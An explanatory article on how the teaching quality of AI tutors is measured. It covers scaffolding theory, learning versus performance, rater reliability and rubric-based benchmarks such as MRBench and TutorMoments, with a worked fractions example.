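# How the teaching quality of AI tutors is measured

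## What good tutoring is and why it is hard to observe

An AI tutor is a language model that people use to help someone learn. It reads what a student writes and replies with an explanation, a question, a hint or a correction. Tutoring software is older than language models. AutoTutor, an early system that held typed conversations with students, worked well, but its builders had to write all its subject matter, teaching strategies and feedback rules by hand (Adak, Hazra and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*). Now a single prompt turns a general model into a fluent tutor, and products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo reach millions of students.

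Developers, schools and researchers want to know which of these tutors teach well. Checking whether a tutor's statements are true is easier than judging its pedagogical quality, which is how well its behaviour serves the student's learning. A correct and complete answer can serve that learning badly. Learning shows up later and somewhere else, such as on next week's homework or in an exam in June, but the evaluator usually has only a transcript. So evaluators mostly score something they can see now, often against a rubric (a written set of criteria), and hope that the score predicts what the student will be able to do later.

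### One mistake and three replies

A student who is learning to add fractions writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. She has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. Here are three things a tutor might write back:

- Reply A: "Good effort, but you added the denominators. Use sixths: 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6."
- Reply B: "Good effort, but not yet. Is 2/5 larger or smaller than 1/2?"
- Reply C: "Nice try, keep going!"

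All three replies are friendly and contain no false statements. Reply A points out the error, gives a method and finishes the sum. It doesn't explain why sixths are the right choice, and it leaves the student nothing to do except read.

In reply B, the tutor also tells her that the answer is wrong, and then shows her how to see it for herself. Two fifths is 0.4, which is less than a half, and adding a third to a half cannot make it smaller. A student who notices this has found a contradiction in her own work, using a check that she can apply to other sums. But reply B doesn't include a method for adding the fractions. She may now be sure that 2/5 is wrong but not know what to do next, in which case her progress depends on the tutor's following turn.

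Reply C offers only encouragement and doesn't make clear that the answer is wrong. It does no harm to a student who has already spotted her mistake, but for almost any other student it is the worst of the three replies.

Choosing between A and B is harder, because it depends on what the student already knows. If she has used common denominators for months and was rushing, B is probably enough, and A takes away her chance to find the slip. If nobody has ever shown her a common denominator, B can convince her that something is wrong, but she can't get any further alone, and the worked sum in A at least gives her a procedure to study. If she can't tell which of 2/5 and 1/2 is larger, she can't answer the question in B and can only copy the numbers in A. She needs something like a number line, which neither reply offers. Any of these students could have written the same wrong line, so a rater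 who sees only that line and the reply has to guess which of them the tutor was talking to.

### Scaffolding, and how much help to give

Educational researchers call help that fits the student in this way "scaffolding". Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the term in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, after studying how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid puzzle. In their account, scaffolding lets a child manage a task that would be "beyond his unassisted efforts". Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, sorts the tutor's moves in that study into two groups. In the first, the tutor narrows the task and draws attention to the features that matter, and in the second, the tutor models a more advanced solution. Reply B is a small example of the first, since it draws the student's attention to the size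 of her answer, and reply A is an example of the second.

On Pea's reading, either of them counts as scaffolding only if the tutor keeps diagnosing what the learner can do, adjusts the help to fit, and withdraws it as the learner improves. Researchers call this withdrawal "fading". Where support never fades, Pea would say that the person and the tool accomplish the task together, which he calls "distributed intelligence". That is fine in general, since plenty of modern work is impossible without computers, but it is a poor outcome for a fractions lesson if the student can do the sums only with the tutor open.

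*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), van de Pol and colleagues' review of a decade of research, identifies three features of scaffolding: contingency (the help fits the learner's current understanding), fading (the help is gradually withdrawn), and the transfer of responsibility to the learner. A scorer needs to know something about the student to judge contingency, and can't observe fading or transfer of responsibility in a single reply because both take place over many turns.

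An older idea, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", underlies scaffolding. He defined it as the distance between what a child can solve independently and what the child can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. Two children can do equally well alone but have quite different zones, and Vygotsky thought that the level a child could reach with help mattered more for instruction than the level reached alone. Pea describes a way of measuring this that later researchers, including Ann Brown, called dynamic assessment. The tester gives a graded series of hints and records how much support the learner needs to finish the task. One student might correct her 2/5 after reply B, while another needs everything in reply A. The boundary also moves as teaching takes effect, so a hint that was right for the first sum may be too much help by the fifth. *The learner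 who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) stresses that teaching changes the very conditions that made a reply suitable.

Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who ran experiments with tutoring software called Cognitive Tutors, gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the practical problem of how a learning environment should balance giving information against withholding it. Too much help leaves the student no thinking to do, but without enough she flounders or practises the mistake. In a passage reproduced in LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, they describe this as a central dispute between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery learning, and they don't take a side. They argue that the best level of help depends on the instructional goal and on the student's knowledge relative to that goal, and that research should work out how.

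Some evidence favours holding back information. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton, again of young children assembling a puzzle, in which the children who learned most had tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

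That seems to count against reply A, but a larger body of evidence supports giving beginners more help. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge learned more from high-support teaching, by about 0.5 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread). Students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more from low-support teaching, by about 0.43 SD. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. It was strongest in higher education, and there are few studies from primary schools, where most children first learn fractions. "High support" also covers much more than giving the answer away. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust any scoring scheme that always gives the higher score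 to the tutor that withholds more.

### Why a general assistant leans towards reply A

A general-purpose assistant has a different job from a tutor. Its developers tune it to give replies that are correct, complete and useful to the person asking, and most people who ask what is wrong with a sum want it corrected. Reply A does that in one turn. By the same standard, reply B looks evasive because it answers a request with a question. Adak and colleagues say that a model trained to be correct will usually give the student the full answer. AI tutors often reveal solutions before the student has worked them out, which researchers call answer leakage. Adak and colleagues attribute much of it to ordinary helpfulness, without any trickery by the student.

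### Performance and learning

*New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) argues from experiments on movement and verbal material that methods that speed up improvement during training do not always improve long-term results or carry over to related tasks, though trainers have often assumed they do. Finishing the sum quickly is therefore not a good goal in itself, because quick, accurate practice does not reliably lead to lasting knowledge.

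Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed the evidence and distinguished performance from learning. Performance is what one can observe during or immediately after practice, and it fluctuates. Learning is the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping a skill over weeks, months or years, and transfer as applying it in situations unlike those of the lesson.

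Learning can happen without any improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats explored a maze daily for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and a third found none until day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once food appeared, its errors fell almost at once to about the level of the rats fed throughout, so these rats had been learning the maze all along, though their behaviour hadn't shown it. In a 1969 study of people climbing a ladder, a group that got little rest climbed fewer rungs in training than a well-rested group, then caught up on a later test.

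Students can also perform well while learning little, which matters more for tutoring. Repeating a task in one block usually improves performance during practice, while spreading the repetitions out usually makes the skill last longer. Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

Reply A could have this problem. If a student works through five sums and the tutor answers each mistake in the style of reply A, she quickly ends up with five correct answers but may never have had to choose a common denominator. On the next sum, she could well write 1/4 + 1/5 = 2/9. With replies in the style of B, the session is slower and she writes more wrong lines, but she may come out of it able to check her own work.

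This is an inference, though, from experiments on mazes, ladders and practice schedules. Making errors also doesn't guarantee learning, since a student who is simply lost makes many and learns little. But the worry is more than theoretical, because trials with real students have found better performance in practice without better exam results.

Asking the student doesn't solve the problem either. Soderstrom and Bjork also reviewed research on how people judge their own learning, and found that learners tend to judge how much they have learned by how well they perform during practice, and sometimes prefer the worse method as a result. A student who thanks the tutor for reply A may mean it and still be wrong about how much she learned from it.

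### From the reply to the delayed test

An evaluator can therefore measure at several points, each further from the tutor's words and closer to what the tutoring is for. In the fractions example they look like this:

1. The reply. A rater reads the student's line and the tutor's answer and scores the answer. This is a turn-level rating.
2. The student's next move, or uptake: what she does with the reply. After B she might write "smaller, so it can't be right". After A she might write "ok thanks", which tells the evaluator very little.
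3. The whole session. A rater can score the conversation from start to finish, including whether the help faded, or count how many sums the student completed.
4. An unaided test. With the tutor closed, she tries 2/3 + 1/4. Her score minus her score on a similar test beforehand is the learning gain, and it needs a comparison group, since students also improve for other reasons.
5. Transfer and retention. Can she work out how much flour two recipes need together? Can she still add 2/3 and 1/4 in three weeks?

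The early measurements are cheap, and each can be tied to a specific reply. The late ones are slow and expensive, and their results are hard to attribute to any single cause. By the time a student takes a test three weeks later, they have also had lessons, homework and perhaps a hundred other replies. With a proper comparison group, though, a late test can show whether one tutor as a whole taught more than another.

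Most research has stayed near the beginning. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each could support, on a five-step ladder that divides the early ground a little differently from the list above:

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component or a response works as intended | 12 |
| Pedagogical quality | 49 |
| Later behaviour or success on the task | 17 |
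| Learning gain in real students | 9 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

They warn against treating the small numbers at the bottom as failures, because many of the studies weren't designed to show learning, and a careful study of pedagogical quality can be better than a sloppy trial. But even among the 34 studies that reported a later outcome for the learner or the task, only 10 measured human learning.

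### Reliability and validity

Two properties that people often confuse determine whether a measurement early in the chain can substitute for one near the end.

Reliability is consistency. If two teachers score reply B separately, or one teacher scores it again a month later, do the scores match? The simplest check is the share of replies on which two raters agree, but chance inflates that number. Suppose two raters each call 80% of replies "good" and do so at random. They will both say "good" 64% of the time and both say "bad" 4% of the time, which is 68% agreement between two people who haven't read anything. Measures of inter-rater agreement correct for this. One of them, Cohen's kappa, is

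κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so if these raters actually agree on 84% of replies, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They have covered half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, which sounds a good deal less impressive than 84%.

A score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. The number of words in a reply is a reliable score, since any two people will get the same count, but it is almost useless as a measure of teaching. Raters could also all agree that reply A is better than reply B because it is clearer and more complete, but their scores would be misleading if students who got replies like A later did worse on their own.

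Construct validity is the extent to which a score captures the quality it is named after, here pedagogical quality. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz cite a 2026 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that the developers of 445 AI benchmarks had rarely established it. Predictive validity is narrower and easier to test. It is the extent to which the score forecasts a later outcome. To test it, researchers score the tutoring, later examine the students without help, and check whether higher-scoring tutoring went with more learning.

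Low reliability limits predictive validity. In classical test theory, the standard theory of test scores, the correlation between a score and any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.49 therefore cannot correlate above 0.7 with learning, however well its designers chose the criteria. A highly reliable score can still predict learning poorly, as the word count example shows. Validity also depends on what a score is used for. A count of how often a tutor reveals the answer might be an excellent measure of answer leakage but a poor predictor of learning for students who have never seen a common denominator.

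## Rubrics that turn learning science into scores

A rubric puts the criteria for judging a reply in writing, so several raters can apply the same ones and other people can dispute them. If a teacher just picked the best of replies A, B and C, nobody else would know why, or whether a second teacher would choose for the same reasons.

Early rubrics for language models as teachers were short. In Tack and Piech's AI Teacher Test (2022), raters read a snippet of a lesson and compared two possible replies on three points: which sounded more like a teacher, which showed a better understanding of the student, and which helped the student more. *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (2023) started from the test's question of whether generative models are good teachers.

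Comparisons like these produce a ranking but don't show the reasons for it. If reply B beats reply A on "helps the student", a developer can't tell whether A lost because it gave away 5/6 or because it never explained the sixths. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) call such criteria too abstract in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*. They add that other groups had since written schemes with different criteria and definitions, which made it hard to compare tutors across studies. They proposed a single rubric with eight dimensions for replies to a student's mistake in mathematics, and used it to build the MRBench benchmark.

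### From a principle to a label

One principle of learning science is that students learn more by taking an active part than by receiving information. Raters can't see active learning in a tutor's reply, but they can see whether the tutor has finished the sum and left the student nothing to do. They therefore judge a behaviour, whether the tutor reveals the final answer. The rubric also needs a fixed set of labels, so that raters' answers are comparable, and a decision about which label is the good one, in this case "no".

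Maurya and colleagues did this for four principles:

| Principle | Dimension | Question for the rater | Desired label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the student | Mistake identification | Has the tutor noticed a mistake? | Yes |
| Adapt to the student | Mistake location | Does the reply point accurately to a real mistake and where it is? | Yes |
| Adapt to the student | Coherence | Does the reply fit logically with what the student said? | Yes |
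| Encourage active learning | Revealing of the answer | Does the tutor give the final answer, right or wrong? | No |
| Encourage active learning; manage cognitive load | Providing guidance | Is there a correct and relevant hint, explanation or example? | Yes |
| Foster motivation | Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
| Foster motivation | Tutor tone | Is the reply encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
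| Foster motivation | Human-likeness | Does the reply sound natural rather than robotic? | Yes |

Each dimension has three labels. For mistake identification they are "yes", "to some extent" and "no", with the middle one for ambiguous cases.

On this rubric, reply A would probably get six of the eight desired labels. It loses one for revealing the answer and another for actionability, since it leaves the student nothing to do. Reply B would get seven. It loses one because it tells the student that 2/5 is wrong without pointing to the step where she went wrong. Reply C gets credit for its tone, for not revealing the answer, and perhaps for sounding natural.

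Each principle loses some of its meaning when it is turned into labels, and "adapt to the student" probably loses the most. A tutor that sent the same accurate diagnosis to every student who wrote 2/5 would get full marks on all three dimensions under that heading, even though it would have adapted only to the mistake.

### What MRBench found

MRBench contains 192 conversations, each of which stops just after the student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Sixty come from lessons with real elementary school students. In the other 132, a human tutor taught a language model that played a middle-school student. Seven language models each wrote the next tutor reply for all 192 conversations. The benchmark also includes 192 replies from human tutors labeled as experts and 60 from novices, for a total of 1,596 replies.

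Four annotators with postgraduate degrees labelled them after training from the researchers. Maurya and colleagues don't describe the annotators as teachers. In a pilot, all four rated the same eight conversations, and their agreement was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. In the main round, two annotators independently rated 40 of the 192 conversations and reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71. That is respectable, but an average can hide low agreement on one dimension. Two people will agree on whether "5/6" appears in a reply much more easily than on whether a hint is relevant.

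The main result for each tutor is what Maurya and colleagues call the desired annotation match rate, which they compute separately for each dimension:

match rate = 100 × (the tutor's replies with the desired label) / (all of the tutor's rated replies)

"To some extent" counts as a miss, just as "no" does. GPT-4 kept the answer back in 102 of its 192 replies, for example, so its match rate on that dimension is 53%. In the table below, rounded to whole percentages, a higher number is always better, including under "Withholds answer":

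| Tutor | Identifies mistake | Locates it | Withholds answer | Guidance | Actionable | Coherent | Encouraging | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76 | 63 | 91 | 67 | 76 | 79 | 92 | 88 |
| Human novice | 43 | 17 | 80 | 12 | 2 | 50 | 90 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 92 | 16 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 46 | 90 | 38 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 85 | 70 | 95 | 59 | 61 | 89 | 55 | 96 |
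| Mistral | 93 | 73 | 86 | 64 | 70 | 87 | 15 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 55 | 74 | 45 | 43 | 81 | 20 | 94 |
| Gemini | 63 | 40 | 68 | 38 | 43 | 57 | 22 | 68 |
| Phi3 | 29 | 26 | 74 | 18 | 12 | 40 | 45 | 52 |

GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B were equally good at finding the mistake and almost equally good at giving guidance. But GPT-4 revealed the answer nearly half the time, and its replies were much less likely than Llama's to give the student something to do. Its typical failure looks like reply A. Maurya and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was a good question-answering system but a relatively poor tutor, and they rate Llama-3.1-405B as the most effective of the seven.

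Like reply C, the novice humans' replies offered short, vague encouragement, such as "this is a good try", and only one of the 60 made the next step clear. Yet the novices withheld the answer more often than GPT-4 did, and so did Phi3, which frequently lost track of the conversation. A tutor can score well on withholding the answer by saying nothing useful, so that score means little unless it is read alongside the score for guidance.

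A tutor's reply can also be actionable without offering guidance. A tutor who writes only "24 × 10 = ?" tells the student what to do without helping her do it. Maurya and colleagues use this example to justify telling annotators to judge each dimension independently.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well current tutors teach. The method is less dated, but Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the rubric for mistakes in mathematics, and that it scores single turns and doesn't measure what the student learns from the conversation.

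### Criteria written for one item

MRBench uses a fixed rubric, so raters answer the same questions about every reply. That makes scores comparable across conversations, but the questions have to be general. For example, no dimension covers whether the tutor noticed that 2/5 is smaller than 1/2, the idea behind reply B.

The alternative is to write new criteria for each item and give each one a weight. TutorBench, a benchmark of tutoring tasks, does this. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, define such a rubric as a list of pairs, each consisting of a statement and a non-zero weight for its importance. A weight can be negative if the statement describes something undesirable. When all the weights are positive, the usual score is

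score = (sum of the weights of the criteria the reply meets) / (sum of all the weights)

For the fractions example, someone might write these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals that 2/5 is wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Withholds the answer 5/6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks something the student can answer | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Has a kind tone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
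| Total | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Replies A and C tie at 6/14, or 43%, even though A gives away the answer and C fails to signal the error. A developer who sees only the total can't tell which problem to fix. The tie also depends on the weights. Both replies have a kind tone and neither asks a question, so they tie only because signalling the error and withholding the answer each have a weight of 5. Lowering the weight for withholding the answer to 2 would put A ahead, 6/11 to 3/11.

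Reporting each criterion separately avoids the problem. Another option is a gate, a rule that a reply scores zero if it fails some essential criterion. With a gate on signalling the error, C would get 0 and A would keep its 6.

Reply B's perfect score assumes that the student can compare 2/5 with 1/2. If she can't, B fails the third criterion but still scores 11/14, or 79%, even though she can't use it. Aich and colleagues define failure score retention as the largest share of the score that a reply can keep after failing one core criterion and passing everything else. They found an average of 95% across 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional tasks and for work at a computer's command line. Longer rubrics tend to do worse on this measure because each criterion carries a smaller share of the total.

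They also checked whether the weights were sensible. Their starting point was Lawshe's content validity ratio, a statistic from 1975 for which each member of an expert panel votes on whether a criterion is essential:

CVR = (number of "essential" votes − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the size of the panel. If four members out of five call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6, and if only two do, it is −0.2. In a well-weighted rubric, criteria with higher ratios should carry more weight. In 12 of the 60 rubrics the ratio was the same for every criterion, so there was no order to compare. Of the other 48, 10 had it backwards, with more weight on criteria that the panel considered less essential.

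The 10 in 48 is a rate of disagreement between human experts and one language model, because the "panel" consisted of five expert personas played by GPT-5.5. The rubrics were also not tutoring rubrics, which could be better or worse. Anyone with five willing teachers could easily run the same check on a tutoring rubric.

### When the right move depends on the moment

In MRBench, the desired label for revealing the answer is always "no." The expertise reversal effect is a reason to doubt that this suits beginners. To account for the effect, a rubric has to make the desired label depend on the situation.

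Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, a preliminary report of 2026 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several partners, do this with a benchmark called TutorMoments. They object that existing benchmarks either always favour withholding help or, like the rubric for Google's LearnLM, tell tutors to avoid both extremes without enough detail about when each kind of help is right. TutorMoments works in four steps:

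1. Experienced US mathematics teachers read transcripts of real online lessons, mostly in mathematics, with students in grades 2 to 7. They mark moments when the tutor scaffolded or pushed for rigour, or should have. Pushing for rigour means asking for harder or more reflective work, such as explaining why a correct answer is correct. The teachers mark where the tutor had to choose, and describe in their own words the situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked.
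2. Claude Opus 4.8 converts each description of the situation into a label, and a majority vote among the teachers decides whether the moment called for scaffolding or for rigour.
3. A candidate tutor receives the transcript up to the marked point and continues the lesson for three turns. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student for the two turns in between.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 describes what the tutor did and decides whether it scaffolded, pushed for rigour or over-scaffolded, which means taking over more of the thinking than the situation required.

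The 27 teachers marked 1,536 moments in 122 lessons, and an average of 3.5 teachers described each. The vote classed 738 moments as needing scaffolding and 260 as needing rigour, and the benchmark uses 260 of each. A tutor earns the point at a scaffolding moment if it scaffolds without over-scaffolding, and at a rigour moment if it pushes for rigour without over-scaffolding. It loses no points for doing both, because over several turns a good tutor may push, see the student struggle and then help.

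Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The informed prompt explained the trade-off between scaffolding and rigour and warned against over-scaffolding. The table gives the percentage of moments at which each tutor earned the point:

| Tutor | Scaffolding, plain | Rigour, plain | Scaffolding, informed | Rigour, informed |
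|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 | 20.8 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 8.5 | 83.1 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5 | 8.8 | 71.2 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 22.3 | 89.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3 | 15.8 | 88.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9 | 4.6 | 77.3 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1 | 2.3 | 73.8 | 40.4 |

With the plain prompt, every model did badly when the student was ready for more of a challenge. Much of this came from helping too much. GPT-5.5, for example, avoided over-scaffolding at only 17% of all moments. The human tutors in the original lessons scored 45.8 for scaffolding and 18.2 for rigour, which puts them in the middle of the models. That comparison is unfair to them, though, because the teachers were told to flag moments the tutor had handled badly.

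The informed prompt raised every score, in some cases enormously. It also described what the scorer would be looking for, so the gains partly show how well a model follows a mark scheme that it has just read. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a further check. They sorted each tutor's actions into categories, such as explaining, hinting or asking for a justification, and compared the mix at scaffolding moments (S) with the mix at rigour moments (R), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

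D(S‖R) = Σ S(a) × log( S(a) / R(a) )

where the sum runs over the categories of action a. It is zero if the tutor uses the same mix in both situations, and it grows as the two mixes diverge.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence rose from 0.143 with the plain prompt to 0.310 with the informed one, so it treated the two situations more differently. Claude Opus 4.8's divergence hardly changed, from 0.173 to 0.181, even though its rigour score quadrupled. Opus already varied its actions about as much as the human tutors did, and the informed prompt seems to have made it more demanding everywhere. The scoring rule allows this because pushing for rigour at a scaffolding moment carries no penalty.

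The scorer is the weakest part of the design. On lessons that Zhang and colleagues had held back for testing, Opus 4.8 detected 90% of the scaffolding that the teachers had described but only 55% of the pushes for rigour. This probably makes some rigour scores too low. It could also favour tutors whose pushes are easy to recognise, such as a direct request to justify an answer, which is the move the informed tutors used most. Over-scaffolding, which cancels the point at either kind of moment, is even harder to identify reliably. At least one teacher had also reported it in 72% of the cases where the scorer did, but two or more had in only 36%. Because Opus 4.8 is also one of the tutors, its scores for its own tutoring may be too high.

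The teachers didn't always agree about the situation either. When several of them commented on whether a moment called for scaffolding, they were unanimous 68% of the time, compared with 63% for rigour. Neither figure is corrected for chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, because teachers may have had slightly different points in the lesson in mind, but some surely reflects different views of what a student needs. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether real students learn more from tutors that score well.

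TutorMoments still seems a better model for future rubrics than a single desired label, because it gives raters a record of what the student had done before, which the fractions example lacked. The transcribed lessons average 384 turns, and someone who has read most of a lesson has a fair idea of whether a wrong sum is a slip.

### Where criteria come from, and how they fail

MRBench's dimensions came from published principles and earlier schemes, while the categories in TutorMoments started from what teachers wrote. A faster method is to ask a language model for criteria. In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) had Claude build, run and write up a study of AI tutoring in which models also played the tutors, students and judges.

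Claude's first rubric scored the tutor on 14 dimensions. Claude proposed them from general ideas about teaching, refined them through trial scoring, and kept those that seemed to distinguish the experimental conditions. That last step is circular because the study was meant to test whether the conditions differed.

An analysis of 1,584 scored turns then showed that the 14 scores mostly rose and fell together. The average correlation between two dimensions was 0.776, and a single component accounted for 80.7% of the variation. Either the dimensions described nearly the same thing in different words, or the judge formed one overall impression and marked everything to match it (a halo effect). Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, but either way the 14 scores carried little more information than one. Overlap also distorts a total score, because a quality that appears under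 three names is counted three times.

The list's 14 dimensions also omitted factual accuracy, and the judge couldn't score one of them, "learner growth", because it couldn't see the student's next message. So Claude reviewed eight established frameworks, including MRBench, along with five for whole dialogues, and produced a new list of eight dimensions. On identical replies, scores from the new version correlated at 0.996 with scores from the version just before it. In its write-up, Claude interpreted this as evidence that the shorter rubric lost nothing. It also means that the dimensions drawn from the literature ranked the replies almost exactly as the old ones had. Taking criteria from respected sources makes them easier to defend, but doesn't necessarily make them better measures of teaching.

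One of the eight new dimensions, "recognition quality", is worth 15% of the marks, and the prompts under test told the tutor to recognise the learner as an independent thinker. Magee acknowledges that these prompts may merely push the tutor towards talk that another language model associates with learning.

Criteria can favour style in a more ordinary way too, and MRBench has an example. Maurya and colleagues don't average their eight dimensions into one score, but it is easy to do from their results, both with and without tone and human-likeness:

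| Tutor | Average of all eight | Without tone and human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 76.2 | 83.8 |
| Mistral | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.4 | 74.1 |

The human experts rank first when all eight dimensions are counted, but drop to fourth without the two about manner (tone and human-likeness), and Llama-3.1-405B then leads by almost five points. Tone accounts for most of this change, because Llama's replies were usually neutral and neutral counts as a miss. If neutral counted as acceptable, every tutor would score 100% on tone, since the annotators found no offensive replies. Five of the seven models beat the human experts on human-likeness, which seems to measure fluent prose.

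Tone matters in teaching because a discouraged student may give up. But encouraging words are about the easiest thing for a tutor to add, and the novices, who helped very little, scored 90% for them. That is a reason to leave tone out of the average score, especially if a developer intends to train a model on that score.

Aich and colleagues list nine ways in which a rubric can fail, and the four criteria for the fractions sum fail in several of these ways. "Has a kind tone" uses subjective language. "Asks something the student can answer" combines two requirements, and a rater who knows nothing about the student can't check the second. "Withholds the answer 5/6" is rigid, because withholding the answer is wrong for some beginners. A tutor can also satisfy it by saying nothing useful. Finally, a criterion is missing, since no points depend on whether the mathematics is correct.

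Language models cannot yet be relied on to find such faults. Aich and colleagues damaged expert-written rubrics in eight of the nine ways and showed them, mixed with the originals, to Claude Opus 4.8. The model named the right fault, or correctly reported none, in 57% of cases. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

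## Teachers and other experts as raters

Most researchers would prefer to have teachers apply their rubrics. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, call human evaluation the gold standard for judging a model, but say it is slow, expensive and hard to scale. Developers usually check an automatic scorer against human ratings before they trust it, so flaws in those ratings can carry over into the automatic scores.

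### Who rates, and what they see

The experts who rate AI tutors have widely varying backgrounds. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 35 raters who reported teaching experience on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants that doesn't verify such claims. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used 51 expert tutors for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, to compare GRE lesson plans written by AI tutors. Raters of AI tutors usually get only brief training, unlike the certified observers who score school lessons in some research projects.

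Raters don't need to be teachers to answer some questions. To check facts, Jurenka and colleagues had general participants flag gibberish and toxic messages, others pick out the messages that made checkable claims, and subject experts look those claims up on the web. Checking 1,330 replies took 39,128 ratings, or about 29 per reply.

What raters can see affects their scores. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues compared human tutors with MWPTutor, a language model constrained by fixed rules, on 210 school mathematics problems. To keep the task manageable, they cut every conversation to five turns, and they didn't show raters the student's original solution. Raters found MWPTutor more engaging than the human tutor when it picked up from the student's last correct step, but less engaging when it ignored the student's attempt and restarted the problem. It restarted only if no part of the attempt matched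 a stored solution. The raters couldn't know that, so some of the engagement score reflects how the researchers laid out the survey.

In most of these studies, raters don't know which tutor they are judging, and the researchers randomise the order or the side of the screen on which each tutor appears. Blinding keeps brand names and expectations about AI from affecting the scores, but raters can still see differences in style. The human tutors in Pal Chowdhury's comparison typed without a spell-checker, and their messages had typos and missing capitals, which may have made them look less engaging.

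Researchers also have to choose how much of a conversation to show raters. A teacher who sees only reply B can tell whether it gives away 5/6, but not whether the tutor later offered a method when the student got stuck. To judge that, she needs the whole conversation, which takes longer to read. Jurenka and colleagues think it also takes more expertise to judge.

When raters score each tutor separately, one teacher may give a 5 out of 7 where another would give the same tutor a 3. Asking them which of two tutors was better avoids this, but it takes longer, and raters may favour whichever tutor they read first. It also gives only relative information, so a tutor can win the comparison and still teach badly.

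Using real learners as the students makes the results more valid, but they are hard to recruit and use a tutor however they like, and it may be unfair to give them one that the researchers suspect is inferior. Many studies therefore ask educators to play learners from a script that gives them a goal, a personality and an opening message. Educators can simulate a conversation on a difficult topic, but they may not ask the naive questions that a beginner would, because it is hard to pretend not to know something basic.

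### LearnLM-Tutor

Jurenka and colleagues used several of these designs on the same two tutors, so their study is useful for comparing methods. One was LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 that they had trained further on examples of tutoring. The other was ordinary Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt.

The first raters were learners, who each spent 45 minutes discussing an educational video with one of the tutors and then answered seven questions about the tutor. They rated LearnLM-Tutor higher on most questions. With just 27 learners in one group and 33 in the other, the only statistically significant difference was that learners who used LearnLM-Tutor felt more confident about applying what they had learned by themselves.

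Educators then read the same conversations one tutor message at a time. At least three rated each message on nine teaching moves, such as identifying a mistake or speaking encouragingly. They first decided whether each move was appropriate at that point and, if it was, judged whether the tutor had made it. Jurenka and colleagues combined the ratings for each message, for example by taking the majority view. Because raters judge appropriateness first, the right move can vary with the point in the conversation, which MRBench's fixed labels don't allow.

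LearnLM-Tutor scored clearly higher for promoting engagement. It also seemed better at identifying mistakes but worse at identifying successes and encouraging the student, though those differences could be due to chance.

For the conversation-level ratings, graduate-level experts played a learner in the same scenario with each tutor in turn. Other educators scored each conversation against a longer rubric and gave LearnLM-Tutor significantly higher scores for asking questions that made the student think and for giving the student chances to respond. Finally, the raters compared the two conversations directly on five broad points. They significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four and had no preference on accuracy.

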